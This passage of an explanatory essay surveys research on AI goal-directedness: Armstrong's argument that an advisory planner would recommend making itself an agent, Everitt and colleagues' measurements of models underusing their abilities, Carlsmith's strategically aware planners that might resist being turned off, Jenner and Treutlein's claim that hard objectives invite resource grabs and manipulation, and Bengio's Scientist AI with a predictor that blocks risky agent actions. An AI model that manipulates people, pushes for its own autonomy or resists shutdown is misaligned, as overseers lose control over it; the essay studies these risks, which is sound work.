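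One of Soares's critics accepts a narrower version of this view. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different settings is particularly likely to want reward, or something that usually comes with it, and that this becomes more likely as the system becomes more competent. He doesn't think long tasks play a special role. In his view, every new language model provides some evidence, so people who expected strongly goal-directed AI should already have changed their minds a little when chat models turned out not to be strongly goal-directed.

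### A planner that recommends itself

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that even a system that only gives advice would push towards becoming an agent. Suppose someone asks such a system for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the system itself, which may be cleverer than anyone else available. The best plan will make full use of it, so for almost any goal the system should recommend turning itself into an agent with that goal. The more capable the system is, the better this plan becomes. The recommendation could also be implicit, in a plan that leads people to consult the system often and always do what it suggests.

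In the comments on the post, a critic replied that a tool does nothing by default, and that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that kept making them. Someone answered that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest creating such an agent. The critic replied that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. A defender of the argument granted that it was certain to hold only in a toy case, and that finding out how far it applied to real systems would take much longer.

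Armstrong's argument starts with a system that already has several of the traits. It must search a very wide range of plans, rank them by results and recognise itself as something a plan could use. Ngo's question-answerer considers only restricted kinds of plan, so it would never come across the option of using itself. The planner's recommendation is also mostly a change in its own autonomy. Companies now routinely make that change to language models without needing a model to suggest it.

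### Whether models use the abilities they have

If ability and drive really are one fact, a model that can do each part of a job should put the same effort into the whole. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested this. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

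GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

where each result is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of what it can do, and 0 means that it does no better than choosing at random.

**Example – Two models build the same tower**

Two models each have to build the tallest tower they can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. Model A measures blocks well and would average 17 cm if it used that skill fully. Model B measures them badly and would average only 16.5 cm even if it made full use of its measurements.

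Both models actually average 16.5 cm, so they perform equally well. Model A scores (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75, and model B scores (16.5 − 15) / (16.5 − 15) = 1, because only model B performs as well as its abilities allow.

Nobody can directly observe what a model would achieve at full effort, so the researchers estimated it from smaller tasks. For the tower, they asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that looked tallest.

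The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and a model could measure one as often as it liked. Each measurement was noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the height, so repeating it gave a better estimate. The models had four main tasks, with three, four or five blocks:

- Information Gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two.
- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
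- Plan and Execute: work out that division and build it, while the software replaces 20% of actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia.
- Combined: do the same without being told the heights.

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested three Gemini models from Google (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was within the margin of error.

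The models usually failed because they measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when finding its height was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them, so its towers were uneven. The researchers found that losing track of longer texts did not explain the drop.

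The models' effort also didn't always match their ability when they had to build. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a configuration that someone else had chosen, but did no better than the other models when they had to choose one and then build it, so their GD scores were lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what it could have done.

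This counts against the strongest form of Soares's claim, because the models had abilities that they did not use to pursue the goal. Weaker forms could still be true. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers knocked down a half-built tower to see whether the model would start again. That suggests a fairly general property, which training might well strengthen. The two highest scorers were also the two newest models, as we would expect if effectiveness brings drive, though two models are very little evidence.

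A model may also score low because it is pursuing a different goal. Developers train models to give short answers and finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues point out that this could conflict with careful measuring. A model that measures only once may be pursuing those aims faithfully. The score also doesn't measure goal scale, because the block towers don't matter after the task ends.

All eight models are several generations old, and none ran in the kind of harness that commercial agents use. The researchers left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, because these often invented the environment's replies. Many current products rely on such models, so the scores may not apply to agents on sale in late 2026.

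### Reading a model's map

A model that is pursuing a goal can also perform poorly because its internal picture of its surroundings is wrong. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this by examining a model's internal activity as well as its moves. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download. It had to cross a grid to a goal square, one move at a time, with the whole grid in view.

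The share of the model's moves that were the best available fell from 97% on 7-by-7 grids to 79% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, but adding a useless object did. When the researchers left a key on the grid with no door for it to open, the model collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress, in which case a habit from training was competing with the goal in the prompt.

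The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that reads information from the model's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. The maps were blurred but put the goal within about two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched its map. Many of its failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

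That figure is probably inflated. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is equally good, so some wrong moves will match a blurred map by luck. The model also may not use the map the probe finds. When the researchers altered the internal activity at a single layer, the model's moves did not change. They had to alter every layer at once to change them.

The same study suggests that the model may not have planned far ahead. Just before the model moved, a probe could predict its next move 66% of the time. The best probe could predict the next five moves in only 7% of cases, though this is far above chance (about 0.1%). The model still reached the goal very reliably on easy grids. It may have been choosing each step afresh, which would fit the critics' picture of a model that helps with whatever comes next.

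### Whether the observer supplies the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from the inside. In their example, a mouse in a maze heads for some cheese. Its goal could be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The same moves fit all three goals, and an experimenter testing for one has to decide in advance how specifically to describe it. If the maze has no cheese, a mouse searching for some may look just like one wandering about. With a second mouse, each may be reacting to what it thinks the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

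Looking inside a system also has problems, since two systems can pursue the same goal by very different means. To show this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. This result is narrow because it concerns the raw parameters of tiny networks. Arghal and colleagues instead read the activity of a much larger network while it worked, and could find the goal square fairly well.

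Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system. They accept that such scores may still be useful, and that accounting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could remove some of the odd cases. A buyer may be satisfied with a score that predicts whether an agent will finish the month's invoices, even if another observer might have described the agent's goal differently.

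What an observer chooses to examine affects the argument over whether the traits arrive together. Someone who watches the whole invoice agent may see persistence that an engineer who examines only the model would not find.

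## The view that the market rewards every trait

Even if the six traits can exist separately, companies may build all of them into the same products because customers pay for each one. This argument is about demand, so it doesn't depend on Soares's claim that ability and wanting are the same thing. Its best-known statement is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, who has added to it since.

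In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI should remain a tool, like Google Maps, and leave action to people. He expected such a tool to be extremely useful and far safer than an agent. Gwern replied that people who used agents would outcompete people who used tools, because agents would be better at acting and also more intelligent.

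### The cost of asking a person

The economic half of the essay relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when some of its steps get faster. If a person approves each action and always takes the same time over it, then however fast the rest becomes,

maximum speed-up = 1 / (the person's share of the total time)

In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions. The firm can at most double the speed of those decisions while that person stays.

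Removing the person also becomes more attractive as the software improves. Suppose the furniture company's agent spends two minutes on an invoice and a clerk spends two minutes approving it. Without the clerk, the process would be twice as fast. If a new model cuts the agent's part to 12 seconds, removing the clerk would make the process 11 times as fast. Gwern thinks a firm may eventually replace the person with quicker or cheaper software, even if it is worse in many respects.

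People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a wrong click. People who rely on a machine may also lose the skills they need to check it.

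Gwern adds that customers mostly want an outcome rather than advice on how to get it. For example, they would rather be at their destination than know the best way to drive there. He accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but writes that "the pressure will always be there".

The speed argument works best for trading, where a fraction of a second can be worth money. If the furniture company has 30 days to pay an invoice, it gains very little from paying 11 times as fast. It saves the clerk's wages, but one payment to a fraudster could cost more.

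The argument is also mainly about autonomy, which isn't one of the six traits. It supports planning depth and flexibility only where the person was deciding what to do next, since the software then has to make those decisions. A trading program can run without people and still follow simple rules. Nothing in the argument concerns goal scale, coherence or self-awareness, and a program that trades every few microseconds doesn't need goals that extend to next week.

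One of the essay's examples does support choice by results. YouTube's recommender used to predict the next video a person would watch. The company then switched to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes. Gwern quotes the lead author, who called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new system accounted for the later effects of each recommendation, which the old one ignored. That extends the goal a little, from the next video to the ones after it, but the goal is still very small compared with those in arguments about power.

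### Choosing what to learn

Gwern thinks the point about intelligence matters more. A system that can choose actions in the world can also choose how to learn and think. For example, it can decide which examples to learn from, how long to work on a hard question, how to design its own network and which experiments to run.

An agent can often learn from far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. Suppose the invoice agent has to learn the amount above which the finance director wants to see an invoice, which is somewhere between £0 and £10,000. About 100 random past decisions would narrow this to a range of about £200. If the agent can choose its own questions, it can ask about £5,000 first, then £2,500 or £7,500 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After seven questions, the range is less than £80. For simple problems like this, reaching an error of ε takes on the order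 of 1/ε random examples but only log(1/ε) well-chosen ones.

Acting can also produce experience that no existing data contains. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games, which brought it to a professional level. It then played against itself and became better than any person, partly because it explored positions that never appeared in those games. A model trained only on sensible human play can fail against a silly strategy that no person would try.

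Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, which makes it as good as a tool, and it can do better wherever action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time left to gain more from exploring than it loses. It also compares the best possible systems and ignores the resources needed to build them. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and may need much more computing power to train, and he calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

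A bigger weakness is that the essay defines action too broadly. It includes attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than others. By that standard, a translation program acts whenever it gives more weight to a difficult word, though this changes nothing outside its own computation. The argument gives some support to choice by results and flexibility, and AlphaGo's success also supports planning depth. But a network that picks its own training examples doesn't need far-reaching goals, an aim that lasts for months, or knowledge of what it is.

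### Broad tasks and the AI chief executive

Ngo's argument from economic pressure depends on the breadth of the task. Nobody can train a system for every situation a broad task may involve, so the broader the task, the more valuable it is for the system to reason about how to reach its goal in ways it wasn't specifically trained to. Ngo thinks a system whose goal is to help its users understand the world might be much more useful than one that answers questions accurately but has no goals of its own. The first might, for instance, explain the misunderstanding behind a student's question before answering it.

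If several training methods could produce AGI, Ngo expects economic pressure to push researchers towards those that produce the most goal-directed systems, provided safety problems don't become serious until AGI is close. If they became serious earlier, customers might prefer less goal-directed systems.

The argument so far supports planning depth, choice by results and both kinds of flexibility. Ngo's example of an AI chief executive extends it to goal scale. He argues that an AGI in a long-term job like this will need the capability and the motivation to choose between actions by their worldwide consequences over years or decades. He therefore expects researchers to try to produce goals that reach further than the tasks used in training.

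A company's board would clearly pay for an AI that can predict how a new factory might affect the business in ten years. It's less clear that the board would need to pay for an AI that is also motivated by those effects, since it could supply the long-term aim itself and ask the AI to compare plans against it. Ngo's example shows that some valuable work has distant consequences, but he gives no separate argument that the system doing the work must care about them.

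### Three reasons to expect planners

Carlsmith makes a more cautious case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first drafted in 2021). He asks whether there will be strong incentives to build "agentic planners" with strategic awareness. An agentic planner uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. One with strategic awareness also understands, about as well as people do, what would happen if it gained more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it uses that knowledge in its plans.

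He gives three reasons to expect such systems:

- They are useful. Selling a product or running a scientific experiment involves choosing actions by their likely outcomes, often with little room for trial and error.
- They may be the cheapest option with the techniques available. A developer might train one general planner and adapt it to many tasks, including tasks that don't need planning.
- They may appear as a by-product of sophistication. A model that developers train only to predict text might start to make plans internally, without anyone intending it.

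Carlsmith counts all of these as incentives. If the cheapest wood for tables is flammable, he argues, firms have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay more for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, customers who only want a capable system could end up with a strategically aware one. Training on large amounts of internet text, for example, seems a poor way to limit what a model understands about its situation.

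He puts the most weight on usefulness, and would be substantially reassured to learn that agentic planners were not uniquely useful. He also lists reasons why an automated economy might mostly do without them. Many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need planning, and specialised systems may need less of it. The AI systems of the time generally lacked planning or strategic awareness, which might indicate what would be valuable later. Developers might also avoid agentic planners because of the risks, or because such systems might deserve moral concern.

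Carlsmith is wary of assuming that AI must do a job the way people do, and thinks such claims have a poor record. For example, people might have expected a self-driving car to need a broad understanding of what was going on around it, but the cars of the time had little. He also points out that a company could get long-term planning from several systems, none of which is an agentic planner.

**Example – A chief executive made of separate systems**

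A company wants to automate its long-term planning. One system generates plans, and another predicts how each would affect earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for other systems.

No single system is trying to raise the company's earnings, but together the systems plan for it, because their designers combined them to do so. A person could do some of the work, such as the ethical check, but Carlsmith thinks people would slow the process more and more as the systems improved, so there would be pressure to automate their part too.

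Carlsmith's reasons support planning depth, choice by results, and self-awareness, which the economic arguments from Gwern and Ngo leave out. But he explicitly does not assume that an agentic planner has long-term objectives or that its objectives stay the same in all circumstances. His definition even includes MuZero, a program that plans moves in board games and Atari games. His case therefore leaves open whether the market rewards goal scale and coherence. None of the three writers argues directly that customers will pay for coherence, though a chief executive who changed strategy every week would do the job badly.

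### What has happened since

Chai and Railton give a recent version of the argument about intelligence in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026. They argue that every action is also an experiment, because a system that acts expects some result, and the actual result may show that the expectation was wrong. Their main example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input.

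They use a driverless taxi to show why this kind of agency is useful. A passenger can name a destination but can't specify every action needed to get there, and the car has no time to consult anyone when it must avoid a crash. The taxi needs some planning depth, choice by results and flexibility, though its goal can end with the journey. Chai and Railton grade agency on seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, but these don't include how far a system's goals reach. AlphaZero had an unusually easy environment for learning by action, because a game has a clear winner and is easy to replay. An accounts department can't let an agent learn by making thousands of wrong payments.

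The general prediction that companies would turn tools into agents has come true. Chai and Railton describe companies as racing to develop agents for almost every aspect of life, and they count coding agents among the most commercially mature. Measuring how much customers value the extra planning would require usage and revenue figures. Carlsmith raised the possibility that the AI of 2021 might show what the economy would want later. By the same reasoning, today's AI suggests that the economy wants agents.

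Gwern's account of where intelligence comes from has a more mixed record. Language models gained much of their ability by predicting large, fixed collections of text, which Gwern treats as the way a tool learns. He himself remarks on how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model, could imitate agents after such training. He counts imitation as a form of reinforcement learning, but that makes his claim harder to test. Reinforcement learning did become important later. Chai and Railton call training on human feedback a vital link between a model trained on text and one that people can use.

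Some of the obstacles that Gwern listed have also appeared. Chai and Railton report that a White House intervention led to a temporary block on access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When they updated their paper, only approved organisations could use the models.

There is much less evidence that the market rewards large-scale goals. Chai and Railton write that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, while the agents choose sub-goals and carry out plans. An engineer tells a coding agent what to build, just as a passenger tells the taxi where to go. This may be because customers only want help with aims they already have. Or agents may not yet be reliable enough for anyone to trust them with a job like that of Ngo's chief executive. In that case, we can't tell from today's products whether companies would pay for an AI with aims that span decades.

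## The view that the market rewards only some traits

Katja Grace expects companies to want AI that falls well short of full goal-directedness. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, she agrees that companies will pay for some goal-directedness but argues that it may not be the kind that makes an AI seek power. Other researchers have proposed designs that leave out several of the traits and could still do much of the valuable work.

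### Handing over an objective

A system without goals can do almost the same mental work as a goal-directed one, but someone has to decide what would achieve the objective and ask the system for each piece. With a goal-directed system, the buyer states the objective and the system works out the rest. Grace thinks this is what makes goal-directedness worth paying for.

An expected-utility maximiser would always find the best action for its goal, but no physical system can be one, because that would take an impossible amount of computation. Grace therefore calls every real system that pushes towards a goal, including people, a "pseudo-agent", and places these systems on a rough spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, and a thermostat that also controls the windows is a little further along. Much further along, a system might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire, all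 to keep one room at 68°F (20°C).

Weak pseudo-agents are towards the thermostat's end of the spectrum. They make an outcome much more likely in a range of circumstances, but they don't look for new ways to achieve it or change themselves to pursue it more consistently. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". Together, these could keep a house tidy. None of them would lead the robot to think about improving itself, so it would have no tendency to become more coherent. She thinks a similar system could run someone's social media accounts.

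The robot hardly chooses actions by their results, plans very little ahead, and might fail in an unfamiliar house. Grace also describes an AI with more of the traits, which behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It makes strategic plans and forecasts how the business will develop, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because people in that role don't do such things. A buyer who needs strategy would have to choose this kind of system, and keeping a strong planner within a role is probably much harder than keeping a reflexive system from planning.

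Grace also observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who try to help the company in unforeseen ways, though she calls this evidence minor and anecdotal. Similarly, if the furniture company's invoice agent found that paying every supplier three weeks late would improve the company's cash balance, the accounts department would probably still want it to pay on time. Grace's observation applies best to routine jobs, since companies give senior managers much more freedom to decide how to reach a target.

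### The most profitable level

Grace accepts that a weak pseudo-agent would carry out an objective less fully than a maximiser. However, people find it hard to specify exactly what they want, and a strong maximiser may do great damage if its goal is slightly wrong. She expects such errors to cause smaller, harmful surprises well before anything threatens the world. Buyers would then want enough goal-directedness to get most of the work done, but not so much that the surprises outweigh the benefits.

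She gives no numbers, but a simple curve illustrates the reasoning. Let g be a system's level of goal-directedness, from 0 for none to 10 for the closest thing to a maximiser that anyone can build. Suppose that, in thousands of pounds a year,

value of the work = 20g − g²

cost of side effects = g²

net benefit = 20g − 2g²

| Level (g) | Value | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
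| 2 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 8 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The company does best at g = 5, where a small increase would add as much cost as value (20 − 2g = 2g). Several things could move that point:

- If developers found better ways to specify goals and halved the cost of side effects, the best level would rise to about 6.7.
- If outsiders bore half the cost, the company would also choose 6.7, which is why Grace expects more goal-directedness than would be best for society.
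- If the work became harder and its value rose to 30g − g², the best level at the original cost would be 7.5.

Grace's conclusion depends on the shapes of the curves. If each level added a steady £20,000 of value, and side effects cost only 0.5g², the step from 9 to 10 would add £20,000 of value and £9,500 of cost. The company should then buy as much goal-directedness as it can get. The conclusion therefore holds only if the cost of side effects grows quickly enough, which would have to be measured for real products.

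Grace doubts that a single scale is right, because a system's consistency and its tendency to make itself more consistent may be quite different. A separate curve for each trait would be more useful to a buyer. For the invoice agent, extra flexibility might keep adding value long after larger goals had stopped doing so.

### Objectives that nobody can achieve yet

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that the danger depends on how hard the objective is to achieve. They accept that an AI could drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But if nobody can currently achieve an objective, a system that reliably achieves it must, almost by definition, find new methods. They expect most of those methods to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people, whether or not the system is a maximiser.

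They also expect people to want AI to achieve harder and harder objectives. An AI that places political advertisements might help a party win an election without doing anything alarming. Once the other party has a similar AI, winning requires a more powerful one. This rivalry would keep raising the value of the next level on the curve above.

The reply is much more convincing for preventing all disease than for matching invoices, which clerks already know how to do. Even for hard objectives, a new route need not be dangerous. A new proof of a theorem, for instance, doesn't require deceiving anyone. Jenner and Treutlein agree that safe routes should exist, but they say nobody yet knows how to build systems that keep to them when the objective is hard enough.

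They also question whether buyers would notice the harm soon enough. People mostly won't build systems they know will turn out badly, but safety methods might work until systems reach some level of ability and then fail suddenly. Or the harm might build up so slowly that nobody notices. The furniture company can learn from a bad year and move from g = 8 back to g = 5, but only if it notices the mistake and survives it.

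### Many bounded services

Several systems working together could find a new route to a hard objective. In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component, with limited time and resources. He called the collection "comprehensive AI services" because together the services could do whatever a general AI agent could, including developing new services.

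The model also covers AI that improves AI. One service could propose designs for a new AI system and others could train and test it, while people decide what to build. Progress could be very fast without any service improving itself or having goals for how the new systems are used.

A service may plan deeply and choose actions by their results within its task. It doesn't need large-scale goals, an aim that lasts from one task to the next, or much knowledge of what it is. It also doesn't need to work across many kinds of task, because the customer gets that breadth from the collection of services.

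Drexler later called this arrangement an "open agency" and compared it to an organisation. Some AI systems draft plans, others criticise them, people choose between the plans, and further systems carry out the parts of the chosen plan. One large model can fill several of these roles, so the idea doesn't depend on customers buying specialist models.

Limiting each part doesn't limit the whole, as with Carlsmith's chief executive made of separate systems. The protection comes largely from people who read the plans and choose between them, and by Gwern's argument about delay, companies have a reason to remove those people. Drexler doesn't claim that services would keep agents out. In one restatement of his model, he wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably. He was offering services as a more transparent way to use the same level of ability.

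### Intelligence without an agent

The computer scientist Boaz Barak separates intelligence from agency in a different place, between a model and the agent that uses it. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he compares intelligence to physical strength. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so it makes sense to measure the strength of the person and the machine together. Similarly, an agent, whether a person or another AI, could use a language model's intelligence without the model having goals of its own.

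Barak expects this division because of the computing power that training takes. Companies use most of it to teach a model to predict the next piece of text. They can do this trillions of times with a fixed collection of text, but they couldn't have a model take trillions of actions and wait for a reward after each one. For a share-trading agent built on GPT-4, Barak attributes 99.9% of the computing power to the predictor. The rest is used for adaptation, such as training on human feedback, which turns the predictor into an agent.

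The predictor itself doesn't need to choose actions by their results, have goals of any scale or keep a lasting aim. Barak thinks it could still help with essentially any problem people can pose and answer in digital form. He imagines a model that reads a year's physics papers and predicts the next one.

The 99.9% figure describes models from 2023, and reinforcement learning has become more important since then. The share of computing power is also a poor guide to who is in control. A forklift's driver weighs far less than the forklift but decides where it goes. Barak accepts that the resulting agent could be dangerous. He concludes only that many agents with competing aims could share the same predictor, which makes a world with one dominant AI less likely. He adds that a world with many such agents might not be any safer.

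He also says he isn't arguing against Gwern. He expects people to build useful agents, and doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. His argument therefore supports the claim that there is a market for intelligence without goals, but as a component of products that may well have goals.

### An AI that only explains and predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would be required by design to have no goals. It would explain the world and predict events but not act to change them.

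They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that estimates whether a photo shows a cat or a dog is not goal-directed if training rewards it only for accurate probabilities. They argue that a system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe. The Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals and can only give probabilities. Removing either goals or affordances should be enough, but they restrict both in case one safeguard fails.

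A system with this design does not choose actions by their results or pursue large-scale goals. It also lacks self-awareness, since it has no built-in knowledge of its situation, and it carries no aim from one question to the next. It can still reason about long plans, including those of other agents.

The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. It gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well:

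weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Each answer is an average over all the plausible theories, using these weights.

**Example – Checking a payment to a new bank account**

The invoice agent proposes to pay £8,000 to a supplier whose latest email gives new bank details. A Scientist AI considers two theories: the supplier has changed banks, or a fraudster wrote the email. The theories explain the email equally well, but the fraud theory takes two more bits to describe, so it gets a quarter of the other's weight. The weights are therefore 0.8 for the change of bank and 0.2 for fraud.

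The chance of losing the money is 1% if the supplier has changed banks and 95% if a fraudster wrote the email. Weighting these by the 80% and 20% probabilities of the two explanations gives an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95, or about 20%. The company blocks any payment with more than a 5% chance of loss, so it blocks this one. A system that relied only on the more likely explanation would have estimated 1% and let the payment through.

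Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for the Scientist AI. It could check an agent's actions in this way, help scientists form hypotheses and choose experiments, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. It would not file expenses, so an office would still need an agent for that.

### Putting a predictor in a loop

A commenter on Barak's post objected that people can very easily turn a predictor into an agent, and that competition pushes them to do so. The commenter's example was AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran a language model in a loop. Barak agreed that people can build agents this way.

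Bengio and colleagues concede the same about their own design. If someone ran the Scientist AI in such a loop, asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers, the result would be an agent. Reporting the results back to the AI could also give it some awareness of its situation. Bengio and colleagues suggest using another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but say that laws and treaties would also be needed.

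In later work, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the loop part of the design. They put whatever agency a product needs into ordinary code around the predictor, where people can inspect it. The predictor estimates the harm each action might cause, and the code blocks actions that seem too risky. *AI Safety (2026)* describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent might propose a software patch and the predictor would forecast its consequences. A buyer can still change the aim in this design, but the design doesn't stop someone else from writing a loop with a harmful aim and no checks.

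The arrangement is safe only if the predictor does not acquire aims of its own during training. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of the predictor's answers. They also label ordinary text as something a person said. If someone wrote in an email that the supplier had new bank details, the predictor would learn as fact only that the person had claimed this, and would have to estimate whether it was true. This should make the predictor less likely to copy the goals and deceptions in people's writing.

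They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with the checks in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by how inaccurate they are. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

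Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong safety judgements that fit together. They give the example of a mental-health chatbot with 100 users, each of whom has 100 critical exchanges with it. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 of them. But one misconception about mental illness could cause thousands of matching errors, so independence is a very generous assumption. The theorem doesn't rely on independence, but they say nobody can directly calculate R or C in practice.

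The proof also leaves out much of what a buyer would need to know. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor, and it assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Blocking a payment, for example, isn't always cautious, since a genuine supplier who isn't paid might stop deliveries. The method for labelling text is still a list of requirements rather than a finished algorithm.

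LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that bases its research on Bengio's proposals, is trying to build the system. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. Donations may matter a good deal to this project. Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote that competition between companies and between countries was selecting for more agentic AI, so they didn't expect the market to choose the safer design without help.

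## How much planning buyers pay for

Companies already sell agents that work for minutes or hours without help, so of the six traits, planning depth is the easiest to compare with what customers buy. However, most of the available figures measure something slightly different. People often treat three quantities as one:

- the length of a task, meaning how long it would take a skilled person
- the length of unattended running, meaning how long an agent works before it stops or someone steps in
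- planning depth, meaning how far ahead the agent looks before it acts.

### Long tasks, long runs and deep plans

A job can be long in one of these senses and short in another. With made-up but plausible figures, the furniture company might give its agent four jobs:

| Job | Time a skilled person needs | Time the agent runs alone | Planning depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match and pay 300 invoices | 10 hours, in two-minute pieces | 1 hour | Low |
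| Watch overnight for a supplier's reply | A few minutes | 12 hours | Almost none |
| Choose which bills to pay before Friday's wages | 1 hour | 3 minutes | High |
| Move the accounts to new software | 3 weeks | Several hours at a time | High |

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's latest results page, explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent runs for two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

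METR also wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because anyone could divide them among many people or copies of a model. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. By that standard, paying 300 invoices counts as a two-minute task repeated 300 times.

Running time is just as easy to misread. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from the company's own customers, cites METR's trend as a sign that agents will be able to run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026. METR rejects that reading, and Jellyfish's own data show that a long run can involve little work. In a small sample of the longest runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one agent had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test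 process to finish. Another checked something every ten minutes and produced no output.

Better models can also finish tasks faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes, so a buyer who took a longer running time as a sign of a better model would choose the lower-scoring one.

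### Why customers want longer runs

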